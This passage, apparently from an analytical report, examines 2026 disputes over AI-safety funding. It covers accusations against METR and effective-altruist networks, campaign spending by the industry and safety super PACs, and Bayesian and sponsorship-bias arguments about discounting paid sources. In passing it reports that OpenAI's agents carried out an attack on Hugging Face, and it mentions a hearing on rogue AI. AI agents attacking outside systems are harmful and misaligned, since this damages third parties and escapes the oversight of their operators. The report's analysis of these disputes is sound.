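OpenAI also gave METR work, signing agreements on 16 November with it and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but said the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. A year earlier OpenAI had accused several nonprofits of hiding links to its competitors, so it would hardly have let METR see its unreleased models if it believed Anthropic was funding the work. This is some of the best evidence against Bass's charge. It doesn't answer Gyges's, because METR depends on OpenAI's permission just as it does on Anthropic's.

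### Jacob Coxon and the Stanford Review

Bass ended his list of the network's products with Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned the week before. Coxon wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In October The Stanford Review, a student publication at the university, made his resignation central to a wider allegation that effective altruists had planned a campaign to use the attack on Hugging Face to build public support for a government-ordered slowdown.

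The Review presented the events as a sequence. By its dating, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced bills on AI two days after the attack was disclosed. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. METR and Redwood published their 91-page investigation on 26 August, Coxon resigned two weeks later, and Amodei's essay followed. At each step the Review looked up the people involved and found that they knew one another, had worked for organisations funded by Coefficient Giving or had accounts on a forum for effective altruists.

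Several of the links are real. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the investigation and is on METR's technical staff, used to work at Coefficient Giving and is married to Christiano. Ties like these support Gyges's complaint that METR's people are too close to those they assess. They are weak evidence of a plan, because many people in a small field will have worked together. A forum account is even weaker evidence, since critics of Open Philanthropy have argued with its staff on the same forum.

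Other links fail when checked:

- **Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.** The Review wrote that Tallinn founded the institute and currently leads it, and that he does the same at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He was one of the institute's founders, but the article gives no source for the claim that he runs it. Another co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, was its president for many years.
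- **Steven Adler's donation.** Adler co-leads Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that supported the letter. The Review linked him to Anthropic because he gave to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy, which gets most of its money from Public First Action, which Anthropic funds. But the money that Public First Action passed to its super PACs came from other donors, as Transformer had worked out, because Anthropic had barred the use of its gift for federal elections.
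- **Page Hedley and FTX.** The Review noted that Hedley, Guidelight's other leader, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, after the exchange had collapsed.
- **The two representatives.** Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's. Federal law forbids companies to give directly to candidates, so such rankings reflect gifts from employees and company committees. Lieu had voiced alarm about advanced AI as early as 2023, well before the 2025-26 campaign, and the attack on Hugging Face gave him an obvious reason to return to the subject.

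The letter named the two nonprofits that had helped organise it, Guidelight and Encode. Its signatories were real employees, so it was not astroturf in the sense used for the campaigns run by Build American AI's contractors.

The Review's best evidence concerns the publicity for Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted the thread, including those of Encode's Nathan Calvin and Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer known for forecasts of AI catastrophe. They probably knew it was coming. Somebody therefore helped to arrange the announcement, which is common when people resign in protest and want attention. This doesn't show that anybody told Coxon what to think, and OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack that gave his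 warning its force.

His behaviour fits poorly with Bass's theory. He accused Anthropic by name two months before its shares went on sale. NDTV reported that he left before his own equity vested, so the resignation seems to have cost him money.

Encode's conduct is also evidence against a single coordinated network. In October Calvin publicly attacked Anthropic over a leaked draft bill that would have overridden much of state AI law. Mowshowitz reproduced the long reply in which Amodei admitted some mistakes and listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying the general release of its Mythos models for months. If Encode had been working for Anthropic, it would have had no reason to start that argument weeks before the listing.

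Mowshowitz had already answered the general suspicion that warnings from laboratory staff are marketing or a bid for regulatory capture. In a post written after a Senate hearing on rogue AI, he discussed interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research had recorded with current and former employees of AI companies. Most were former employees, he wrote, because cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current ones from speaking, "especially when they work at Anthropic". He argued that companies that wanted to spread fear would not silence their own staff, and that worried employees would not have to resign before they could talk. His example was Robert O'Callahan, who had just left a team at Google that was designing faster AI chips.

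This is a good argument against the charge that the companies direct the warnings. It is weaker against the Stanford Review, which blamed a movement that spans the companies and outside nonprofits. The silence was also far from complete. By the Review's own count, 1,300 employees signed the July letter while still in their jobs, and Anthropic's chief executive made much the same appeal in September.

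## How much money each side spends

Bass and The Stanford Review described the safety movement as backed by a fortune, and safety advocates say much the same about the industry's super PACs. Many comparisons between the two sides use different kinds of sums. Good Ventures held about $10 billion in 2025, more than 130 times the roughly $76 million that Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, took in for the 2026 elections. But the $10 billion is an endowment that has to fund many years of grants, for malaria and clean water as well as AI, while the $76 million was given for one election campaign.

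Pledges also differ from receipts, because a donor can withdraw a pledge. Research grants differ from lobbying because a lobbyist works for a particular law, while a laboratory study may not help the cause its funder favours.

### Leading the Future's $50 million and $125 million

News reports in February 2026 differed on how much Leading the Future had raised. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reported that donors had given $50 million and that the group planned to spend up to $125 million. Pigman, of the news agency AFP, reported that it had already raised $125 million, "according to official filings".

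The super PAC's filing to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, contradicts him. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers 15 August to 31 December 2025, when the group received $50,310,579, including about $210,000 in bank interest. Half of the money came from Andreessen Horowitz's management company, which attributed it equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and Perplex AI gave the remaining $100,000.

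The $125 million was the group's own total and, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site, also covered affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. Those super PACs add less than $1 million of outside money, so about $74 million of the total had not passed through any committee that must name its donors. The group also claimed $70 million in cash at the start of 2026, when its super PACs can't have held more than about $50 million. The nonprofits must have held at least $20 million, unless the group was counting pledges as cash.

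Pledges probably explain much of the gap. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. The Brockmans had pledged a second $25 million but backed out, according to a September New York Times report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The four sums of $25 million come to $100 million, about what Leading the Future said it had when it launched, but the group has not confirmed that it counted this way.

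Axios reported that by April Leading the Future was claiming more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, but the public filings never showed nearly that much. The best running count is in Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's newsletter. Its *Leading the Future* gives $80.8 million for the whole network in November 2026, but this seems to count $5 million twice, once when Leading the Future received it and again when it passed the money to an affiliate. The listed donors add up to about $75.9 million. The newsletter's *Networks* gave $75.8 million in July, so the network's super PACs raised almost nothing in the last months before the election. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave 99 percent of the money. The industry's super PACs depend on even fewer donors than the safety campaign, which open-weight supporters criticize for relying on a few rich ones.

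Meta set up its own committees for state elections, announcing $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a committee in California. By June both were dormant, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, and Meta's smaller committees in Texas and Illinois had spent $1.9 million. Kimelman (2026), in *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics*, counted $39 million that technology companies spent in 2025 to influence California policy. The figure includes spending by cryptocurrency companies, so only part of it concerns AI.

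Federal lobbying is even harder to attribute to this dispute, because companies report their lobbying costs each quarter as one total for all subjects. Meta also lobbies on privacy, Nvidia on chip exports and Andreessen Horowitz on cryptocurrency. Leaving lobbying out understates the industry's spending, although Anthropic lobbies too.

### Public First Action and Guardrails Alliance

Public First Action, the nonprofit that opposes Leading the Future, had set a goal of $50 million. On 30 June it said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Outsiders can't check this total. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift in February, and the company gave another $20 million in July. A person familiar with the matter told Axios at the end of June that Anthropic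 had given nothing since its first gift, so the total should have passed $100 million in July, with about 40 percent from Anthropic.

The group's three super PACs must report their independent expenditures, the legal term for spending on advertising for or against candidates. In late October, Citation Needed's *Public First* counted $23.3 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) has a later figure for the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, which raises the total to about $25.9 million. At least $15.4 million of the money Jobs and Democracy raised came from Public First Action. Anthropic employees gave the super PACs about $3.3 million under their own names, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Transformer also lists gifts from Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees, so some of the money for stricter rules came from people whose companies might have to follow them.

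Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is more than twice the advertising spending in the filings. Transfers to other committees, such as $3 million for Scott Wiener's congressional campaign, explain part of the difference. The rest is hard to fit with the group's income, because Anthropic's $40 million cannot go to elections, which leaves about $60 million of the $100 million. Public First may have raised more after July, or it may be counting public education that Anthropic's gifts were allowed to pay for.

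NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more, whereas Citation Needed counted $37.3 million in independent expenditures. The network had raised about $76 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It must therefore have spent around $55 million in all, some of it on staff, consultants and its nonprofit, which would explain the difference.

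Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes the industry's groups, started only in June and spent much less than they did. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it spent $612,000 against a Republican in North Carolina. TechCrunch reported that it spent more than $1 million against two other candidates, Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives that figure as the combined total for both races, but the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites the same report for more than $1 million in each. Including $300,000 in support of Gomez's opponent, the group spent at least $1.9 million in total, and possibly closer to $3 million.

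### Philanthropic grants

Good Ventures is the largest pool of money on the safety side. It is also the hardest to compare with a super PAC, because only part of the $600 million or more that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away in fiscal 2025 went to AI. According to Forbes India, the couple has given $617 million over the years to three health charities that work on malaria, deworming and vitamin A, among other things.

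In the earlier disputes, journalists and critics traced AI grants worth about $68 million over several years. About $43 million went to research organisations such as Redwood Research, RAND and SecureBio. The other $25 million went to groups that work on policy, train policy staff or pay for journalism, chiefly the Horizon Institute, GovAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Tarbell Center. The division is rough, since the Center for AI Safety also does research and RAND's research is meant for officials. The total is also a minimum, because it covers only grants that somebody had a reason to look up, and leaves out the grants of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the campaigns of the Future of Life Institute.

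Adding Public First's $100 million brings the documented and claimed money on the safety side to about $170 million, a sixth of the $1 billion that David Sacks attributed to the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The missing grants would narrow the gap, but Sacks would still need to show several hundred million dollars more to support his figure.

| Side | What the figure counts | Amount | Date | Source |
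|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Leading the Future, receipts | $50.3 million | August to December 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Industry | Leading the Future network, outside money received | About $75.9 million | November 2026 | Citation Needed |
| Industry | Leading the Future network, independent expenditures | $37.3 million | November 2026 | Citation Needed |
| Industry | Meta's two largest state committees, announced | $65 million | February 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
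| Industry | Meta's state committees, spent | $1.9 million | June 2026 | *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* |
| Safety | Public First Action, its own claim of money raised | More than $80 million | June 2026 | Axios |
| Safety | Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | February and July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Safety | Public First's super PACs, independent expenditures | About $25.9 million | October and December 2026 | Citation Needed, Transformer |
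| Safety | Guardrails Alliance, spent | At least $1.9 million | November 2026 | White, UA.News |
| All causes | Moskovitz and Tuna, annual giving | More than $600 million | Fiscal 2025 | Forbes India |
| All causes | Good Ventures, endowment | About $10 billion | 2025 | Forbes India |

### Where Anthropic's and Brockman's money belongs

Two of the largest donors sell closed models or help run a company that does, so anyone comparing "industry" spending with "safety" spending has to decide which side to count them on.

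Anthropic's $40 million counts as safety-side money in a comparison of who funds the campaign for stricter rules, because Public First Action campaigns for those rules and against federal laws that would override the states. In a comparison of corporate donors with everyone else, it counts as corporate money. It does not belong in a comparison of election advertising.

Brockman's $25 million belongs on the industry side because he gave it to Leading the Future, which, Reuters reported, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The gift came from him personally rather than from OpenAI, though he has an obvious interest in the company's success. His public position is milder than the group's. He wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and he signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September 2026.

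The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to the Brennan Center. That gift is separate from the second $25 million that they pledged to Leading the Future and then withdrew. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, credited the couple with $50 million, mainly for Republicans, which seems to combine their gifts to the two super PACs. Only the half given to Leading the Future counts as AI money in this report.

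### The ratio under different counting rules

In February 2026, safety advocates could say that the industry had two and a half times as much money as their side, or nearly four times as much counting Meta's committees. Both ratios compared what the industry planned to spend with what Public First hoped to raise. Neither forecast was accurate. Leading the Future spent less than half of the $125 million, Meta's largest committees were still dormant in June, and Public First passed its goal.

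| What is counted | Industry | Safety | Industry to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026: planned spending against Public First's goal | $125 million | $50 million | 2.5 to 1 |
| The same, with Meta's committees | $190 million | $50 million | 3.8 to 1 |
| Money each network claimed to have raised by April (industry) and July (safety) | $140 million | $100 million | 1.4 to 1 |
| Money traced to Leading the Future's donors against Public First's claim | $76 million | $100 million | 0.8 to 1 |
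| The same, without Anthropic's gifts | $76 million | $60 million | 1.3 to 1 |
| Independent expenditures by the two networks | $37.3 million | $25.9 million | 1.4 to 1 |
| All reported midterm spending, with Meta's and Guardrails Alliance's | $56 million | $65 million | 0.9 to 1 |

Independent expenditures give the most reliable comparison, because both networks had to report them to the same agency under the same rules. By this measure, the industry spent moderately more. The size of its lead depends heavily on one race, a Democratic primary in New York in which Public First spent $15 million. Excluding that race, Leading the Future spent $29 million on advertising and Public First $11 million, a ratio of 2.7 to 1.

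Counting only groups that campaign on open weights would exclude most of the money, because the Leading the Future and Public First networks did not make the release of model weights an election issue. The American Edge Project would count, but there is no separate figure for its spending on open-source AI.

Another comparison sorts the money by each donor's position on open weights. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, who support open weights, gave Leading the Future $50 million. Anthropic and its employees gave the other side about $43 million, which puts supporters of open weights slightly ahead before counting the $25 million from Brockman and his wife. OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights in July, and if the couple's gift is classified by that signature, the ratio is 1.7 to 1 in favour of open weights. If it is classified by the closed models that OpenAI sells, the ratio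 is 1.4 to 1 the other way. Anthropic is also hard to classify, since it had opposed a ban on open models. The ratio is a poor guide to who is winning the argument over open weights, because its direction depends on how one couple's gift is classified.

### What the money bought in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided. Public First supported 17, of whom ten won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but many of its candidates were running in seats that their party was almost certain to hold. The network spent $27.4 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election, most of that in safe seats. White (2026) wrote in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the super PACs "went undefeated in races they were always going to win". A donor who supports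 a candidate in a safe seat cannot claim to have changed the result, but a grateful member of Congress may remember the help.

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost, which NDTV Profit called perhaps the industry network's highest-profile achievement. The defeat may have warned other legislators, but the industry gained little in the district itself because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The advertisements against Bores were about his former job at Palantir, which worked for the immigration authorities, not his views on AI, so it is hard to read the result as a vote on AI rules.

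In South Carolina, the network backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator whom the Democrat Annie Andrews called "Data Center Darline". Early reports put the spending at $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and Citation Needed later counted $5.2 million. According to Transformer, half of that came from Building the Future, a super PAC the network set up late in the campaign. Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Two other Republicans whom the network backed with more than $500,000 each, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost. Guardrails Alliance had spent money against both.

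Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, won a Republican-held seat after Public First spent about $600,000 against the incumbent. In his primary, he had received $977,000 from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Wiener, the author of SB 1047, also won a seat in Congress. Among Republicans, Public First spent about $1.6 million helping Scott Singer against a rival for the nomination in a Florida district. Singer then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat for whom Leading the Future had spent just over $300,000 in the primaries.

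Neither network can take much credit for these results, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Voters were also angry about data centres and rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reported. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do more harm than good. Public First's Democratic winners benefited from the same mood that defeated Graham. A better test of the spending's effect would compare similar districts with and without AI money, but most of the money went to a few unusual races.

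White found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, and that the PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio, so the loss there is only weak evidence about AI groups.

The strongest case that Leading the Future succeeded would be that it kept candidates quiet. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the group had tried to intimidate legislators into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. Doug Calidas, who works for an AI safety group, described the same fear after Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent heavily in 2024. The filings don't show when a legislator drops a bill for fear of a super PAC. However, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5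 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Donations from AI company shares

The safety side's money could soon far exceed any of these sums. In September, Stan reported that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covered gifts to all causes and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic did so in November.

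Even a small share of Berger's $40 billion would change the ratio. A fifth of one percent, spent on campaigns for AI safety, would be $80 million a year, more than Leading the Future raised for the whole 2026 election. One percent would be $400 million a year, or $800 million over a two-year election cycle, more than ten times what Leading the Future raised. If Anthropic's founders put the full $120 billion they have pledged into foundations that paid out 5 percent a year, the usual legal minimum, the annual grants would be $6 billion. A twentieth of that, spent on AI policy and research, would be four times Leading the Future's total.

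These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows what share the donors will give to AI safety. Share prices may fall, and the founders have pledged the money but have not yet given it all away. US charities are barred from supporting candidates, so donations made through foundations could not pay for super PACs. They could pay for researchers, fellowships, journalism and policy groups, the kinds of influence that Bordelon, 1a3orn and Bass had criticised. The ratio would therefore change most outside elections, where the safety side already does most of its spending. Anthropic's employees can still give their own money to candidates, and they have more to give after the listing.

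The industry's donors also have plenty of money. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election and said it would campaign again in 2028. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to political causes in the 2026 cycle, according to Miller and colleagues. That is more than Public First Action claimed to have raised from all its donors by the end of June.

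## What a funding trail can and cannot prove

Knowing how much each side spends does not tell a reader whether to believe it. The capture charge and the astroturf charge both try to get from the money to that judgement, and they use the same argument. Let F be the funder, A the person or group it pays, and C a claim that A makes:

1. F pays A.
2. F gains if people believe C.
3. A asserts C because of the payment.
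4. So A's word is no evidence for C.
5. So C is false.

Critics rarely write out all five steps, and careful ones stop before the end. Marc Andreessen stopped short in 2023, when he conceded that the Baptists in his account could be right. Readers often supply the missing steps themselves, though each step needs its own evidence.

### From a payment to a false claim

Kevin Bass's charge against METR depends on Good Ventures funding METR, and no public record shows that it does. A critic could point instead to Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder whose fund has supported METR, but would still need to know the size of his grants, because a donor who supplies 2 percent of a budget has less influence over the recipient than one who supplies 80 percent.

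The payment for the congressional fellows is certain, but the donor's gain is not, because Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, opposed the licences that were supposed to help the company. Open Philanthropy does gain whenever officials take its cause seriously, as a critic could answer, but donors to a malaria charity gain in the same way when people believe that bed nets work. If "gain" includes the success of a cause, every donor gains when their cause succeeds, so this kind of gain is no reason to suspect Open Philanthropy more than others.

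The influencers of 2026 are the clearest example of people saying something because they were paid. A creator might have agreed with Build American AI's sample script, but almost certainly would not have made the video without the fee. Nobody has comparable evidence about the fellows or the biosecurity researchers.

A claim can still be some evidence when it comes from a source that stands to gain from it. 1a3orn counted Anthropic's 2023 warning about biological weapons as more than zero evidence, which was right as long as Anthropic would have been at least a little less likely to report a danger if its experts had found none.

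A claim may be true even if the word of the person making it is worthless. Fei-Fei Li's reading of SB 1047's shutdown clause was defensible when she made it, although Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Y Combinator's claim about jail was false because of how California defines perjury, and it would have been just as false coming from someone with no investments.

### Testimony, arguments and data

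An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim. Textbooks often list it as a fallacy, but *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) treats it as a pattern of reasoning that is sometimes sound. Its simplest form concludes that nobody should accept a person's argument because that person has a bad character. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but can fail in exceptional cases, as "birds fly" fails for penguins.

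Walton listed questions that a critic should ask about any such attack, and two apply directly to funding: whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the attacker concludes that the speaker deserves less trust or that the claim is false. In his example, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity, although the parent could answer that nicotine is addictive. But the child goes too far in rejecting the advice as worthless, because the parent may have good evidence that smoking damages the lungs.

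Public First Action campaigns for transparency but withholds the names of its donors. That secrecy is a reason to doubt its commitment to transparency, but it has no bearing on whether AI companies should publish their safety tests.

According to *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, someone who doubts a statement made on a person's say-so is responding to a statement, not to an argument. Funding matters most for such statements, because the listener has only the speaker's word to rely on. Listeners can examine the reasons given in an argument, and other people can reanalyse data.

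The papers on biological weapons made some claims that readers could check and others that they had to take on trust. Readers could see from Gopal and colleagues' account of their hackathon that it lacked a search-only group, without knowing who paid for the event. But they had to take the team's word that the extra training on virology papers made little difference. The SecureBio employee who said that researchers had evidence too dangerous to publish gave readers nothing to check. Funding was most relevant to that claim, and the employee disclosed the funding.

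Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. So a legislator who knows that a grant can't change a bill's wording may still read the bill less charitably after hearing about the grant.

### How much to discount a paid source

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much less a paid source's word is worth. Researchers who study arguments in this way measure an argument's strength by how far it rationally changes someone's beliefs, according to *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023), and they have applied the method to ad hominem arguments. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which can be written in terms of odds:

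odds of C after A asserts it = odds of C before × (chance that A asserts C if it is true ÷ chance that A asserts C if it is false)

Suppose a legislator thinks C has a 30 percent chance of being true before anyone speaks. Of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true. A disinterested expert who asserts 80 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones would assert 240 true claims and 140 false ones. If she asserts C, its probability therefore rises to 240 out of 380, or 63 percent.

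A paid advocate asserts 90 percent of the true claims and 75 percent of the false ones. He therefore asserts 270 true claims and 525 false ones, so his support raises the probability of C to 270 out of 795, or 34 percent. The table adds two more sources and shows how probable the legislator should consider C if each source declines to support it.

| Source | Asserts C if true | Asserts C if false | Probability of C after the source asserts it | Probability of C after the source declines |
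|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Paid advocate | 90% | 75% | 34% | 15% |
| Advocate who ignores the facts | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Advocate who almost never passes up a true claim | 99% | 75% | 36% | 2% |

If an advocate would assert C equally often whether or not it was true, the legislator's estimate that C is true stays at 30 percent after she hears him. His assertion could lower her estimate only if he were more likely to assert C when it was false. Funders generally pay for claims that help them, and some of those claims are true.

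Suppose the legislator mistook the paid advocate for a disinterested expert, reached 63 percent confidence in C, and then learned about the payment. She should go back to 34 percent. If she went down to 10 percent, she would be treating the payment as though a disinterested expert had declined to support C. These percentages are invented, and in practice it is hard to estimate how often a paid source would support C even if it were false.

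Published data can restore much of what the payment took away. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, gives a formula for evidence that reaches people through a witness:

chance of the report if C is true = (chance of the report if the evidence exists × chance that the evidence exists if C is true) + (chance of the report if it doesn't exist × chance that it doesn't exist if C is true)

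Suppose the expert and the advocate run the same experiment, which gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if C is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. The expert always reports what she finds. The advocate announces a positive result 95 percent of the time when he gets one and 70 percent of the time when he doesn't. The chance that he announces a positive result is therefore 90 percent if C is true (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 75 percent if C is false (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8).

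These are the paid advocate's percentages in the table, so his announcement alone brings the legislator's probability to 34 percent. If he also publishes the data and her staff can confirm that the result was positive, they can ignore his announcement, and the probability rises to 63 percent. This assumes that the experiment was a fair test and that he did not run several experiments and publish only the one he liked.

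The table also shows why a statement against interest carries weight. The paid advocate's support moves the legislator up by only four points, whereas his refusal moves her down by 15. For example, RAND had large grants from Open Philanthropy, but its January 2024 study found no significant benefit from using a language model to plan a biological attack. A reader who expected RAND to report a danger should give this result more weight than the opposite result, although a study can also miss a real effect because it is too small. Anthropic's opposition to a ban on Chinese open-weight models in 2026 is a weaker example, because the company gave up little by opposing it.

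Funding can also change how many sources a legislator thinks she has heard. Two disinterested experts who judged the evidence independently would raise her confidence in a claim from 30 to 87 percent. If the second only repeated the first, her confidence should rise only to 63 percent. The four documents that cited the MIT classroom exercise in 2023 therefore counted as one source on that point. A shared funder is weaker evidence of repetition than a shared citation, because two grantees of the same foundation may have run separate experiments.

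### Studies of how funding affects findings

Medical researchers have measured how much the findings of clinical trials vary with who funds them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that they can do this because most trial reports name their sponsors. A typical study sorts all the trials of a class of drugs by funder and compares the results.

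Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with others, covering more than 8,000 trials in all. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had found that the product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would have. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

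Sponsored studies also had conclusions that matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies (0.70 to 0.98). Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared findings on harm, too few to show a difference.

Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored trials more often did well on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane concluded that standard checks can't explain the bias.

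The choice of comparison may explain part of the difference. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can follow every rule without testing whether a competitor's drug works better. The 2023 hackathon had a similar limitation. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that look likely to work, in which case some of the difference reflects good judgement.

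Reviews of existing research give a different kind of test, because reviewers can all read the same studies. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995 to see whether their conclusions were associated with the quality of the review, the authors' affiliations or other characteristics. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with links to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful.

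The figure of 88 is almost certainly an odds ratio, which can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities. If 90 percent of the industry's authors had found passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 9 percent of other authors had. That tenfold difference is still far larger than the one in drug trials. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them, so most readers could not have given the industry-funded ones less weight.

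*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juices. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the work than when no company had. None of the 16 experiments funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 that had mixed funding or no industry funding.

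These studies give good grounds for caution about research on AI by Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia or OpenAI. They are weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy, because they compare companies with all other funders, a group that would normally include foundations. A foundation committed to a cause could distort research too, but these studies don't measure that. Their results are averages across many studies, so they can't show which sponsored study is wrong.

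### Selection and influence

A funder's grantees may agree with it because it picked people who already held its views (selection) or because people changed what they say to get or keep the money (influence). Both produce the pattern that 1a3orn and Bass found, in which most of the people a funder supports say what it would like to hear.

Several kinds of evidence can separate them:

- **Earlier statements.** A person who asserted C before the grant did not get the opinion from the grant. The hackathon author who replied to 1a3orn said that the team ran the experiment partly to explain a concern it already had about future models, which suggests selection.
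- **What happens when the money stops.** SB 1047's audit clause outlasted Dan Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan, which were therefore probably not the reason he supported it.
- **Applicants who narrowly missed a grant.** If they hold much the same views as the winners at first and the two groups drift apart afterwards, the money has probably had an influence. The fellowships would suit such a comparison if Horizon kept and shared its records of applicants.

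The influencers are the best example of influence in the AI dispute, because their agency supplied the message. Influence through fear is harder to detect. If Habryka was right that an applicant could lose a grant by criticising Moskovitz in public, the effect would be in what people did not write, which no archive of grants would show. Luke Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected major premises of its work. That counts against the strongest versions of both explanations, but he did not say what share of the money those people received.

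Selection can mislead the public without making any individual less honest. Suppose 1,000 specialists have an opinion on C and only 100 of them believe it. A funder who pays those 100 to write papers, advise officials and testify has changed nobody's mind, but a legislator who hears from all 100 and from a handful of the others will think that most specialists believe C. To correct that impression, she needs to know how many specialists hold the other view and who, if anyone, pays them to come to Washington, which she cannot learn by checking each witness for bribery.

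### The standard of proof for capture

The argument so far has been about whether to believe someone. A charge of capture makes a further claim about policy, and it needs its own proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wrote that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too easily, and they set out three things that a convincing case should provide:

1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
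2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward a special interest.
3. Action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

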